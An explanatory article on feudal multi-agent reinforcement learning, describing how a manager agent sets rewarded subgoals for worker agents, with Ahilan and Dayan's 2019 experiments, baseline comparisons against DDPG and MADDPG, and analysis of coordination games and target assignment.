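# Feudal multi-agent hierarchies: one manager directing several learning workers

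## Learning in teams and the feudal idea

In a feudal multi-agent hierarchy, one learning program, the manager, sets targets for several others, the workers, which all act in the world at once. The manager earns a reward when the group as a whole does its job well, and each worker earns a reward for reaching its own target. Both levels learn by trial and error. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) introduced the arrangement and its name, abbreviated FMH. It builds on earlier research on agents that learn side by side and on a 1992 proposal for splitting a single learner into ranks of command.

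### One learner, then several

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a new observation together with a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, often as a set of probabilities rather than one fixed choice. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less:

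R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation if the agent follows its policy. An action-value function, usually written Q, estimates the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. Many current methods train an actor, which holds the policy, together with a critic, which holds the value estimate. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is called the action's advantage.

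The standard model for several agents acting in one world is the Markov game. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. Ahilan and Dayan define agent i's reward as rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), so it can depend on the other agents' actions. The agents' rewards may be identical, which makes the game fully cooperative, directly opposed, or anything in between.

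A small task makes this concrete. Three robots move about on a plane and have to cover three targets, one robot to each. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used a task of this kind under the name cooperative navigation. In the version that *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, robots and targets start at random places in a square two units wide, an attempt lasts 25 time steps, and at every step all three robots receive the same score:

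score = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

where d₁ is the distance from target 1 to whichever robot is nearest to it, and likewise for the others. The best possible score is zero. Lowe and colleagues also gave the robots bulk and charged them a penalty for bumping into one another.

### Why one shared score is hard to learn from

Rewarding every robot with the team's score causes problems, even though the score measures exactly what the designer wants. Ahilan and Dayan designed their method to address the causes of these problems.

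Suppose robot A learns as if it were alone, treating B and C as part of its environment. Early in training B wanders at random, and A finds that heading for the left-hand target earns reward. Later B learns to go left as well. The same move by A from the same spot now adds little or nothing, because only the nearest robot counts. A's value estimates are out of date, even though the physics has not changed. This problem is called non-stationarity, because an agent's environment keeps changing as the other agents in it learn. Lowe and colleagues point out that it breaks an assumption needed for the convergence of Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values. It also spoils the replay buffer, a store of past experience that agents reuse for training, since the old records describe teammates who no longer behave that way.

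Their remedy was to give each agent a critic that receives every agent's actions during training. Given those actions, the probability of each next state doesn't depend on the policies that chose them, so the environment stays stable for the critic even as the other agents' policies change. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone. In cooperative navigation with two agents, this method brought agents slightly closer to the targets than independent training did, with roughly half the collisions. It requires collecting every agent's observations and actions during training, which Ahilan and Dayan note is not always possible.

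The robots must also agree on a plan. Three robots can divide three targets among themselves, one each, in six ways. If each robot picked a target at random, only 6 of the 27 possible combinations, about 22 percent, would cover all the targets. Trial and error does not easily settle which of the six plans to use, because how well a robot does by heading for a given target depends on the plan the others are following. Two robots following different plans, each good in itself, can end up at the same target. Letting the robots communicate would help, but they would have to learn a code while still learning to move. Ahilan and Dayan observe that most approaches to this rely on extra conveniences, such as a channel through which the training signal itself can flow.

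The shared score also hides who did what. Suppose that in one step robot A moves 0.3 units closer to its target while B drifts 0.5 units away from its own. The team's score falls by 0.2, and the learning rule discourages both moves, A's good one included. Over many attempts the noise averages out, but the averaging takes longer with every robot that joins. Lowe and colleagues worked out a bare case in which N agents each choose between two actions at even odds and the team scores only if all the choices match. The chance that a single trial pushes learning in the right direction then shrinks in proportion to 0.5 to the power N. For three agents that comes to one trial in eight, and for ten to about one in a thousand. (The sum works if just one of the two unanimous choices wins. If both did, the even-odds start would be perfectly balanced and there would be no right direction to find.)

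A single program could control all the robots, replacing the separate learners. This removes the problems of dividing credit and coordinating plans, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. In a University of Edinburgh (2025) lecture on multi-agent learning, three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and by the same arithmetic ten robots would have about 60 million. A critic that evaluates all the robots' actions together has a milder form of the same problem.

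Ahilan and Dayan took their idea from companies, where a manager usually gives people different objectives even though they all work toward the same end. Dayan had helped develop a version of this idea for a single learner 27 years earlier.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) wanted to speed up learning by letting it happen at several scales at once. They arranged a learner as a chain of command. A manager at the top sets a task for a sub-manager, who breaks it down and sets a smaller task for the level below. Only the lowest level acts in the world. A sub-manager does not need to understand its commands at first. It learns which behaviour earns reward under each command, and the command comes to mean that behaviour.

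Under reward hiding, one of the scheme's two principles, a manager rewards its sub-manager for doing what it was told, whether or not that serves the manager's own task. A sub-manager is rewarded for carrying out a foolish order and gets nothing for ignoring an order, even if it happens to bring about exactly what the manager needed. This is useful early in training, when the managers' orders are mostly bad, because the lower levels can become good at reaching the places they are sent to before anyone above them knows which places are worth reaching. The manager alone is responsible for choosing good orders, and it answers to its own superior for those choices.

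Information hiding limits what each level knows, so each level has a smaller problem to learn. A sub-manager does not see the task its manager received from above, and the manager's own superior does not see how the manager carried out that task. A manager needs to know only whether its order has been met and roughly how much effort that took. Dayan and Hinton conceded that a sub-manager who knew the larger aim could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, but they argued that, taken to its limit, this would leave every sub-manager with the whole problem to learn.

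The experimenters tested the system on a maze. They divided the grid into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for every region at every level. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or tell the level below to search for the goal inside the current region. A level updated its estimates only if the levels beneath it had followed orders, so managers did not learn from the results of disobedience. On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal learner was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but later it reached the goal much faster. When the experimenters moved the goal, the feudal learner was again slow at first because it kept searching the old location. It then explored efficiently because it already knew how to get from one region to another.

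The evidence is thin. Dayan and Hinton said they had made little effort to tune the learning settings and asked for care in reading the results. The learner also took some poor routes because the division of the grid into quarters did not fit the barrier in the maze. They also noted that a sub-manager has to learn to obey every order it might receive, useful or not, and that the division into regions has to suit the task. The worst weakness they listed is that a manager with a coarse view may miss details that determine what happens next, which can make the problem insoluble at its level.

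A quarter of a century later, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues at DeepMind rebuilt the idea with neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They put a Manager module and a Worker module inside one agent. The Manager learns an internal map of the game and sets goals as directions on that map, looking ten steps ahead. The Worker picks an action at every step and earns a bonus for how closely the agent's recent movement on the map matches those directions. The Manager learns from the game's reward alone. The researchers kept the Worker's training signal from flowing back into the Manager, because otherwise the goals would have become internal numbers with no meaning of their own. The system did far better than a strong conventional network on a range of Atari games and on memory tasks in a 3D world.

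It was less strict than its ancestor about reward hiding, because its Worker maximises a weighted sum of the game's reward and the bonus for following directions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, compares the two approaches and finds that nobody has yet examined the trade-off thoroughly. The difference matters more with several workers, since the reward that designers withhold from a worker may be the only thing that ties its behaviour to the rest of the team.

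### Too many chiefs

In both systems, each manager directs only one worker at a time. A manager in the maze had four regions beneath it, but the agent could be in only one of them, so only one sub-manager was active. FeUdal Networks has only one worker. Ahilan and Dayan call this the "too many chiefs" inefficiency. A manager with a single subordinate can divide work into successive steps, which accounts for the gains in the maze and the Atari games. But it cannot choose which worker does a job, get two things done at once, or send the faster worker to the farther place.

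Adding a manager to the three robots eases much of the earlier trouble. The manager is a fourth agent that cannot move but gives each robot a target. Each robot's reward rises as it gets closer to its target, and only the manager receives the team's score. The manager picks among the six good plans, so the robots don't have to agree on one. When A moves 0.3 units closer to its target, its reward goes up whatever B has just done. Once the robots reliably go where they are sent, they also become a fairly steady part of the manager's surroundings. But the manager now has the difficulty of learning from the shared score. It has to find out which of the 27 possible assignments raise the score, and it will be misled as long as the robots are bad at following orders.

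Once there is more than one worker, they can get in each other's way, which could not happen to the sub-manager in the maze because no one else was moving. For example, three robots that set off at once for three different targets may have paths that cross. If the manager rewards each robot only for its own progress, a robot that gives way loses reward and one that shoves past gains some, while the resulting delay counts only against the robot that was shoved. Under the shared score, the delay would have counted against both. A robot also earns nothing for covering a target that a stuck colleague cannot reach, even if it is standing next to that target. The manager has to set targets so that workers pursuing their own rewards still serve the whole team, which economists would recognise as a principal-agent problem.

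Ahilan and Dayan acknowledged that giving agents different rewards helps to assign credit but also introduces elements of competition. They did not think this was always harmful, and gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks improve by being trained against each other. Those networks are opponents by design, however, whereas three robots sent to cover three targets are not meant to compete for the same stretch of floor.

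## How a manager turns messages into rewards and both levels learn

The designer of an FMH system first decides who reports to whom. Ahilan and Dayan arrange the agents as a tree, with one manager at the root and every worker answering to a single manager. A worker can set subgoals for workers of its own, so the tree can have any depth, although all the experiments use two levels. A worker could also have two managers, but the designer has to avoid loops. If agents A and B set each other's subgoals, each could give the other one it had already reached, and both would earn the highest reward while the task went undone. In a tree, the chain of subgoals always starts from a manager whose own reward comes from the environment.

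The designer also picks the manager. The best choice is the agent that observes what matters for the whole task. Agents that see less but can move make suitable workers. In the experiments the choice is obvious, because one agent knows which target is correct and usually cannot move. Ahilan and Dayan thought a system might learn its own hierarchy, but they did not try this.

### From message to reward

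A manager directs its workers by sending messages, and each message has two effects. The worker observes it, and it selects the worker's reward function from a list that the designer wrote beforehand. Suppose there are three landmarks, red, green and blue, and the manager has one message for each. While message g is in force, the worker earns at every step

worker's reward = −(distance from the worker to landmark g)

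The formula stays the same throughout training, and the message changes only which landmark it refers to. The worker can calculate this reward on its own, because it observes both the message and the positions of the landmarks. The manager's reward is the task reward:

manager's reward = −(distance from the worker to the correct landmark)

When there are several workers, each with its own correct landmark, the manager's reward is the average over the workers. The manager earns nothing for being obeyed, so if it names the wrong landmark and the worker goes straight there, the worker earns the highest reward available and the manager earns a poor one. When the manager names the correct landmark, the two rewards are the same.

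Reward hiding is not quite complete in FMH. In a second task, Cooperative Coordination, workers also receive their own penalty when they collide, regardless of the manager's instructions.

Sending a message counts as an action, so the arrangement is still a Markov game. The manager learns which message to send in each situation, but the designer fixes what the messages mean. The Manager in FeUdal Networks, by contrast, learned its own hidden space of goals. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also drops the hand-set distance and derives workers' rewards from the advantage of the level above.

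### How each level learns

Ahilan and Dayan train every agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an existing method designed for a single learner. The actor is deterministic, meaning it gives one action for each observation instead of a set of probabilities. After every step, the agent stores the observation o, the action a, the reward r and the next observation o′ in its replay buffer. At intervals, it draws a batch of these records and uses them to adjust both the actor and the critic.

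For the critic, the agent computes a target value from each record:

y = r + γQ̄(o′, μ̄(o′))

The target y is the reward received plus the discounted value of continuing from the next observation. Q̄ and μ̄ are slow copies of the critic and the actor, which move 1 percent of the way towards the current networks at each update. Without the copies, the target would shift every time the estimate did. The agent then adjusts the critic to bring its estimate Q(o, a) closer to y.

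For the actor, the agent works out how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and it adjusts the actor to move the action in the direction that raises the estimate:

∇J = E[∇μ(o) · ∇ₐQ(o, a)], taken at a = μ(o)

The first factor is the effect of the actor's weights on the action, and the second is the effect of the action on the estimated value. The rule relies on actions that can change by small amounts, but a message is picked from a list, so it needs an extra technique. Lowe and colleagues, working in the same simulated world, used the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, a smooth approximation of a random pick that lets the training signal pass through.

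In FMH each agent learns on its own. The manager's critic receives only what the manager observes and the messages it sends. A worker's critic receives only the worker's own action and what it observes, including the manager's current message. This decentralised training uses less information than multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), the method of Lowe and colleagues, in which critics share information across agents. MADDPG otherwise has the same learning rule as DDPG. Ahilan and Dayan compared FMH with DDPG as the baseline for agents that learn separately from a shared score, and with MADDPG as the baseline for agents that share information while they train.

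Giving messages a fixed meaning also keeps the workers' records in the replay buffer accurate. Suppose a speaker and a listener learn from a shared score, and the listener has a record of hearing message 2, walking to the red landmark and doing well. If the speaker later starts to use message 2 for blue, that record becomes misleading. An FMH worker's record of hearing message 2 and earning reward for approaching landmark 2 stays correct even if the manager changes its behavior. The manager's own records can become outdated as the workers learn, because they show how well the workers carried out an order at the time.

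### Why a manager gives up on goals too early

Take a manager with two goals to choose from. Reaching the far goal is worth 10 to the task, reaching the near one is worth 6, and failing is worth nothing. Early in training the workers reach the far goal 30 percent of the time and the near goal 90 percent of the time:

far goal: 0.3 × 10 = 3

near goal: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

A manager that learns from results will rate the near goal higher and send the workers there, which is the better choice for now. But if practice raised the workers' success rate on the far goal to 90 percent as well, the far goal would be worth 9, more than the near goal. The far goal becomes the better choice once the workers reach it more than 54 percent of the time.

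Workers practise only the goals the manager sets, so if the manager settles on the near goal too soon, the success rate on the far goal stays at 30 percent and the manager's low estimate of it remains accurate. Ahilan and Dayan expected that a manager would underestimate its subgoals early in training and might discard the ones that are harder for workers to learn.

The replay buffer prolongs the problem. In the paper's experiments it could hold 10 million steps, but a full run of 100,000 episodes produced only 2.5 million, so nothing was ever discarded. When training ended, the manager's buffer still contained its earliest orders, given to workers who could not yet carry them out.

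Their first remedy is to train the workers before the manager. For 10 epochs of 1,000 episodes each, the workers learn while the manager sends messages but its networks do not change. An untrained manager picks its messages almost evenly, so the workers practice every goal. In the example, the workers would reach both goals 90 percent of the time before the manager began to compare them. Ahilan and Dayan note that this depends on the set of goals being fairly small. With a new goal every 8 steps, 10,000 episodes of 25 steps give a worker about 2,500 attempts at each landmark if there are 12, but would give it only about 30 at each if there were 1,000.

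The second remedy is to make the manager keep to its choices. An untrained manager that picks a new message at every step rarely names the same landmark twice in a row, so its workers have little chance of reaching any landmark before their targets change. Ahilan and Dayan therefore repeat each message for 8 steps, which gives an episode room for three full attempts and one extra step. This length suits their steep discounting of future rewards. With γ at 0.75, about 90 percent of the weight in a worker's return at the start of an attempt falls on the eight steps during which its target stays fixed.

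### One speaker and up to ten listeners

Ahilan and Dayan tested this mainly on Cooperative Communication, a task that Lowe and colleagues had introduced. Two agents, a speaker and a listener, are on a plane with several coloured landmarks, and the listener has to reach a particular one. The listener sees every landmark's position and colour, but not which landmark is correct. The speaker sees the correct colour, but it cannot move or see the listener. It sends a message at every step of a 25-step episode. In the original version, both agents receive the same score, which gets worse the farther the listener is from the correct landmark. The agents learn from the score but do not observe it while they act, so the listener cannot find the landmark by trying directions and watching the score change.

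In the three-landmark version, Lowe and colleagues found that DDPG agents reached the target in only 32.0 percent of episodes after 25,000 training episodes, against 84.0 percent for MADDPG, even though the speaker only has to pass on what it sees. Four other single-agent methods did worse than DDPG. The DDPG speaker ended up always sending the same message, and the listener ignored it and went to the middle of the landmarks, the best place to wait without knowing which one is the target. Lowe and colleagues suspected that the speaker was getting contradictory feedback, because a wrong move by the listener lowered the score and so penalised the speaker even when it had sent the right symbol. They also found that conventional methods could learn the task if the listener only had to name the colour in a single step, or if the agents and landmarks always started in the same places.

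For FMH, Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager and the listener the worker. They made the task harder by using up to 12 landmarks and up to 10 listeners. Each listener had its own target and received its own message from the speaker. Every method trained for 100 epochs, which for FMH included the 10 epochs of worker pretraining. For comparison, they added a centre-of-mass policy, in which a listener goes to the middle of the landmarks. The table gives the average reward per episode in the last epoch. Scores closer to zero are better, but none can reach zero because a listener needs time to get to its target.

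| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

If these scores are sums over 25 steps, then with 12 landmarks the FMH listener was on average about 0.31 units from its target, compared with 0.64 for the MADDPG listener and 0.78 for the centre-of-mass listener.

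On the small versions of the task, with one listener and three or six landmarks, MADDPG did slightly better than FMH. The difference is within the reported margins of error at three landmarks, but at six it is about three times as large as either margin. MADDPG also learned faster at three landmarks, levelling off after 24 epochs, while FMH took 56.

The gap between FMH and MADDPG opens as the task grows. FMH's score barely changes between one listener and five, while MADDPG's falls to about that of a listener that ignores its messages. At 12 landmarks, and with three listeners, MADDPG was still improving when training stopped at 100 epochs, so those scores are weak evidence of where it would have ended up. FMH had not levelled off at 12 landmarks or with ten listeners either. With five and ten listeners, MADDPG had levelled off at roughly the centre-of-mass score, after 75 and 59 epochs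 respectively.

Ten listeners was also the hardest case for FMH. The manager sends ten messages at once and gets back one average score, so it faces the credit problem that the hierarchy removed for the workers. This probably explains much of the drop to −8.96, though Ahilan and Dayan did not test it. The comparison at ten listeners is also a little uneven. The listeners shared a single network under FMH and DDPG but learned separately under MADDPG. Separate learning made training so slow that Ahilan and Dayan ran MADDPG with 3 random seeds instead of the usual 10. They found that sharing made no real difference to FMH and helped DDPG slightly, but they did not report its effect on MADDPG. They chose the training settings on the six-landmark task and found that the same values suited both FMH and MADDPG, so they do not seem to have favoured their own method in that choice.

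At 12 landmarks they also recorded the order in which the two levels learned. The worker's reward rose during pretraining. Soon after the manager began to learn, it changed its message less within an episode, and the worker's reward rose again. The manager started to name the correct landmark more often only after that, and in the end it did so every time. As expected from the argument for the hierarchy, the worker became reliable while the manager was still incompetent, and the manager could then learn from the worker's reliable behaviour. A steady message is not enough to show success, though, because the DDPG speaker that Lowe and colleagues observed sent a perfectly steady message that carried no information.

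Ahilan and Dayan also tested pretraining and message repetition separately at 12 landmarks. Without pretraining, FMH did worse but still substantially better than MADDPG and DDPG. Repeating messages mattered far more. When the manager could send a new message at every step, FMH did about as well as MADDPG, but repeating each message just once improved it greatly.

Repeating the speaker's messages hardly changed MADDPG's learning curves. The paper's explanation is that a MADDPG speaker's message has no effect on the listener's reward. The listener is always working towards the true target, whatever messages it receives, so it gains nothing when the speaker keeps to one message. An FMH worker's target is whatever the latest message names, so its target changes whenever the message does.

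### The goals came with the right answers

The strongest objection to the comparison is that the agents were solving different problems. FMH starts with a list of goals in which every landmark has its own message, and the correct goal is always on the list. During pretraining, the worker learns to go to the landmark that each message stands for. The manager then only has to learn which message goes with each colour it sees.

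Under MADDPG or DDPG, the speaker and the listener start with symbols that mean nothing. With one symbol per landmark, there are 6 ways to pair three colours with three symbols, 720 ways for six, and about 479 million for twelve. Any of these codes would work if both agents used the same one, but the listener can't tell what a symbol means until the speaker uses it consistently, and the speaker gains nothing from being consistent until the listener pays attention. The FMH manager has a much easier job. It can try 12 messages for each of the 12 colours, which gives 144 combinations, and the worker will reliably show it where each message leads.

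Ahilan and Dayan state this condition in their abstract, where they write that FMH does better "given an adequate set of subgoals from which to choose". They also called it most important to study how agents could construct and agree on a language for goals. The table's results for 12 landmarks and for many listeners are evidence that a team learns much faster when someone has already given its signals a meaning. They are weaker evidence that rewarding agents through a manager is better than rewarding them all with the team's score.

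Ahilan and Dayan could have separated the two explanations by pretraining a listener to walk to whichever landmark a symbol names, then training it alongside a speaker on the shared score. If MADDPG had then caught up, the vocabulary would explain most of the gap. They reported neither this test nor one in which the manager's list lacks the goals that the task needs.

The repetition test is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the vocabulary alone produced FMH's large lead. FMH without repetition had the same vocabulary and a pretrained worker, but it did no better than MADDPG, so FMH also needed a manager that kept to its goals. Keeping to them did little harm in this task because the correct landmark never changes during an episode. In a task where the best goal changes every few steps, a manager that has to repeat each message eight times would often send its workers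 to places that no longer mattered.

FMH had less help than MADDPG in one respect, because its agents trained on their own information while MADDPG's critics saw what every agent observed and did. FMH may therefore be a good choice when a designer can easily list the useful goals but cannot collect every agent's observations, as with robots that keep poor contact with each other. It is less suitable when nobody knows the useful goals beforehand.

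### Stronger baselines since 2019

These scores are no longer current. A year later, Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, returned to the same task and worked on the problem FMH had avoided, how agents can learn a code that keeps changing. They kept the shared score and the meaningless symbols. Whenever the listener learned from an old record, they replaced its message with the one the speaker would now send in the same situation, so that the listener's old experience matched the speaker's current code.

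They tested this with one listener and five landmarks, averaging over 20 runs. Plain MADDPG and another method with centralised critics reliably reached only about four of the five targets. With the corrected messages, both reached all five more often. Individual runs with the correction often jumped suddenly from four targets to five, while plain MADDPG changed slowly. The correction also helped in a version with two listeners and a speaker that had its own target to reach. This shows that part of MADDPG's trouble in 2019 came from its outdated records, and that better learning can fix that part without a vocabulary or a manager. These results don't show whether the corrected MADDPG would match FMH with ten listeners, because Ahilan and Dayan did not run FMH again.

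The 2020 results also show how much a baseline depends on its settings. MADDPG handled six landmarks almost perfectly in 2019 but struggled with five in 2020. The 2019 networks had 256 units in each layer, compared with 64 in 2020, and the 2019 runs lasted 100,000 episodes, compared with about 40,000 for typical runs in 2020. Either the smaller networks or the shorter training could account for much of the drop in performance.

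DDPG is no longer the standard method for agents that learn separately. Ahilan and Dayan chose it because it had done best of the single-agent methods that Lowe and colleagues tried. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh experience instead of a replay buffer and limits how far the policy can move in one update. They tested one version with a critic that sees everything (MAPPO) and another in which each agent learns only from its own information (IPPO). Both used a shared team reward. They tuned the older methods as extensively as PPO and averaged results over ten runs.

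On the speaker and listener task, MAPPO did better than MADDPG, and IPPO did only slightly worse than MAPPO. Like the DDPG agents that had failed, IPPO agents share a score, cannot see each other's observations and have to invent a code. So DDPG's failure in the 2019 table does not show that separate learners with a shared score are bound to fail, and may have had more to do with DDPG itself.

Separate learners can still fall behind on harder tasks. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the two versions of PPO in battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. IPPO matched or beat MAPPO on all five maps from an older benchmark. On a newer, harder benchmark, it trailed MAPPO on five of six maps. In the worst case, IPPO won 21.8 percent of its games, while MAPPO won 39.8 percent.

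An earlier study, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), ranked the methods differently on the speaker and listener task. QMIX, which combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team, scored best at −11.59. MADDPG scored −12.73, MAPPO −14.35 and IPPO −15.56, though IPPO's scores varied widely between runs.

These scores are not comparable with those in the FMH table because the original task uses the squared distance to the target, while Ahilan and Dayan used the unsquared distance. They made the change because all the methods learned slightly better with it.

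Training length matters here too. The 2019 runs lasted 2.5 million steps. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared newer methods on the same family of tasks, which it describes as relatively simple, and trained PPO-type methods for 10 million steps and DDPG-type methods for 5 million. A method that learns to use a code after 10 million steps might still have looked like a failure in the 2019 table.

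The studies that tried PPO on the speaker and listener task used the task's standard version, which has one speaker, one listener and three landmarks. FMH had no advantage on that version in 2019, so these studies don't test its lead on the larger ones. Nobody appears to have published a replication of FMH, or a trial of PPO with 12 landmarks or ten listeners.

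## How a manager coordinates workers, and when that fails

In Cooperative Communication, each listener's success was independent of the others'. Coordination is harder because the best instruction for one worker depends on where the others are going. Ahilan and Dayan studied coordination first in a game small enough to solve by hand, then in a task where three workers must divide three targets among themselves.

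### Two players who must choose differently

Players X and Y each choose action A or action B at the same moment. Both score 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. In each cell, X's payoff comes first:

| | Y plays A | Y plays B |
|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| X plays B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. X on A with Y on B is an equilibrium because either player would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. The same is true of X on B with Y on A. In a third equilibrium, both players choose by tossing a fair coin. Each player then differs from the other half the time whatever it does, so it averages 0.5 and gains nothing by switching. The players can get stuck there even though both would do better in either of the other two.

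The payoffs treat A and B alike, so the players can't use them to decide who should take which. If both run the same deterministic policy and observe the same thing, they always choose the same action and never score. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained several learning methods on this game in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. The methods that gave the players no way to tell themselves apart succeeded about half the time, as they would if each player chose by tossing a coin. In the method that succeeded every time, each player drew a random number and showed it to the other, and the ranking of the two numbers determined who took which action.

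Ahilan and Dayan settle it by making X the manager. Before anyone plays, X sends one of two messages. Message g_A means that Y earns 1 for playing A and 0 for playing B, whatever X does. X's own payoffs stay as they were:

| After message g_A | Y plays A | Y plays B |
|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| X plays B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action A is now dominant for Y because it gives Y a higher score than B in both rows. A rational Y therefore plays A, so X can ignore the right-hand column. In the remaining column, X scores 0 for A and 1 for B, so it plays B and both score 1. Message g_B leads to the opposite outcome by the same steps, so X can choose between the two good equilibria.

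Communication alone would only partly solve the coordination problem. In the original game, X could announce that it was about to play B, but Y should answer with A only if it believed the announcement. When the message changes Y's reward, Y should play A even if it has no idea what X will do.

The method extends to N players who choose among N actions and score only if all their choices differ. The manager names a different action for each of the other players, which takes N − 1 messages, and plays the remaining action itself. With three players, it could name A for one worker and B for the other, then play C. This is one of many games in which agents do best by spreading out. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014) describes a well-studied branch of these, dispersion games, in which the agents don't mind which of the good outcomes they end up with. The players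 here don't mind either, so nobody has a reason to object to the manager's choice.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the worker must follow its reward reliably. If Y obeys 90 percent of the time, X averages 0.9, but if Y obeys half the time, the message helps no more than a coin toss would. With ten players, the manager needs nine workers to obey at once, and if each obeys 90 percent of the time, all nine do so only 39 percent of the time. Second, the messages must name the actions the team needs. If the team scored only when Y played a third action C, messages for A and B would be useless. Third, the manager must know the game. A manager that wrongly believed that matching choices scored would send g_A and play A. The result would be the top left cell of the second table, where the manager gets 0 and the worker gets 1, so the worker's reward would not reveal the mistake.

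Appointing a manager is also not enough if it gives no instructions. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of a language model collect coloured balls without exchanging messages. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With the randomness in the models' output turned off, the pairs completed no episodes. Giving one copy the title Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because the titles did not determine which agent should take which ball. Both agents went for the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

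Yuan and colleagues then prompted each agent to work out a division of the targets from the scene and take the part its role indicated. This raised the success rate across their benchmark from 71.1 percent, when each agent tried to predict the other's next move, to 99.6 percent. A team whose members all see the same scene may therefore not need a manager to divide the work. In Ahilan and Dayan's larger experiment, only one agent saw the information that mattered.

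### Three targets among six landmarks

The Cooperative Coordination task has six landmarks on a plane. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly picks three as green targets and makes the other three blue decoys. Three workers have to cover the green landmarks but cannot see the colours. A fourth agent, the manager, sees the colours and sends messages but cannot move. All the agents see one another's positions and velocities. The workers are large, and each agent in a collision receives a penalty of 1.

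In FMH, Ahilan and Dayan applied the collision penalty only to the workers that collided and left collisions out of the manager's reward. Under MADDPG and DDPG, all the agents shared every penalty, including those for collisions they had nothing to do with.

After 150 epochs of training, FMH scored considerably better than both other methods. Ahilan and Dayan then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 episodes. By the last step of an episode, the FMH workers covered on average more than twice as many of the three targets as the MADDPG agents, which must therefore have covered fewer than 1.5 on average. Collisions were very rare under FMH and more than four times as frequent under either of the other methods.

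The result for targets is strong evidence that the hierarchy helped the team divide the work, although one objection is that FMH began with a ready-made list of goals. The collision result is harder to interpret. FMH workers may have collided less because the manager sent them to different places, or because each worker was penalized only for its own collisions, which is a much clearer learning signal than a shared penalty. Ahilan and Dayan did not run MADDPG or DDPG with individual penalties, so we can't separate the two causes.

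In another version, the manager could move. It and two workers had to cover the three targets, so the manager had to send two messages and take the third target itself. This is the N − 1 arrangement from the matrix game, but with the targets' positions changing between episodes. The manager learned both to direct the workers and to cover a target, and the team again outperformed MADDPG and DDPG.

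A manager can also match workers to jobs. To test this, Ahilan and Dayan made one worker half the normal weight and the other two twice the normal weight, so that the light one could reach distant targets sooner. They trained the team on the usual random layouts, then tested it on a "two near, one far" layout. The agents start at the bottom of the area, with two targets in the bottom 40 percent and the third in the top 30 percent. The manager gave the far target to the light worker in all 10,000 episodes. A manager that covered all three targets but ignored speed would have done so about a third of the time.

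The team had not trained specifically on that layout, so the manager seems to have learned a general rule about which worker to send far. But the light worker appears to have been the same agent throughout, so the manager could have learned that this particular worker was fast without learning to judge speed by watching. It would need that ability if the team's members changed.

### How many assignments there are

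Each of the three workers can go to any of six landmarks, so the manager has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible assignments. Six of these assignments, or 1 in 36, cover all three targets.

Near misses are common, since 72 of the 216 possible assignments cover exactly two targets, while 111 cover one and 27 cover none. If a manager picked landmarks at random and its workers always arrived, they would cover 1.26 targets on average. The MADDPG agents covered less than 1.5, so they may have done little better than random assignment.

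With N workers, N targets and as many decoys again, N! of the (2N)^N possible assignments are fully correct:

| Workers | Landmarks | Possible assignments | Fully correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 216 | 6 | 1 in 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 4,096 | 24 | 1 in 171 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 120 | 1 in 833 |
| 10 | 20 | about 10 trillion | about 3.6 million | 1 in 2.8 million |

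A manager can learn a correct assignment step by step if the score rises with each target covered. Suppose workers 1 and 2 are both heading for the red target and worker 3 for the green one, which leaves yellow uncovered. Sending one of the first two to yellow covers all three targets, but sending both leaves red uncovered. A manager that controls the messages to both workers can learn to change only one message, whereas two separate learners may both switch to yellow.

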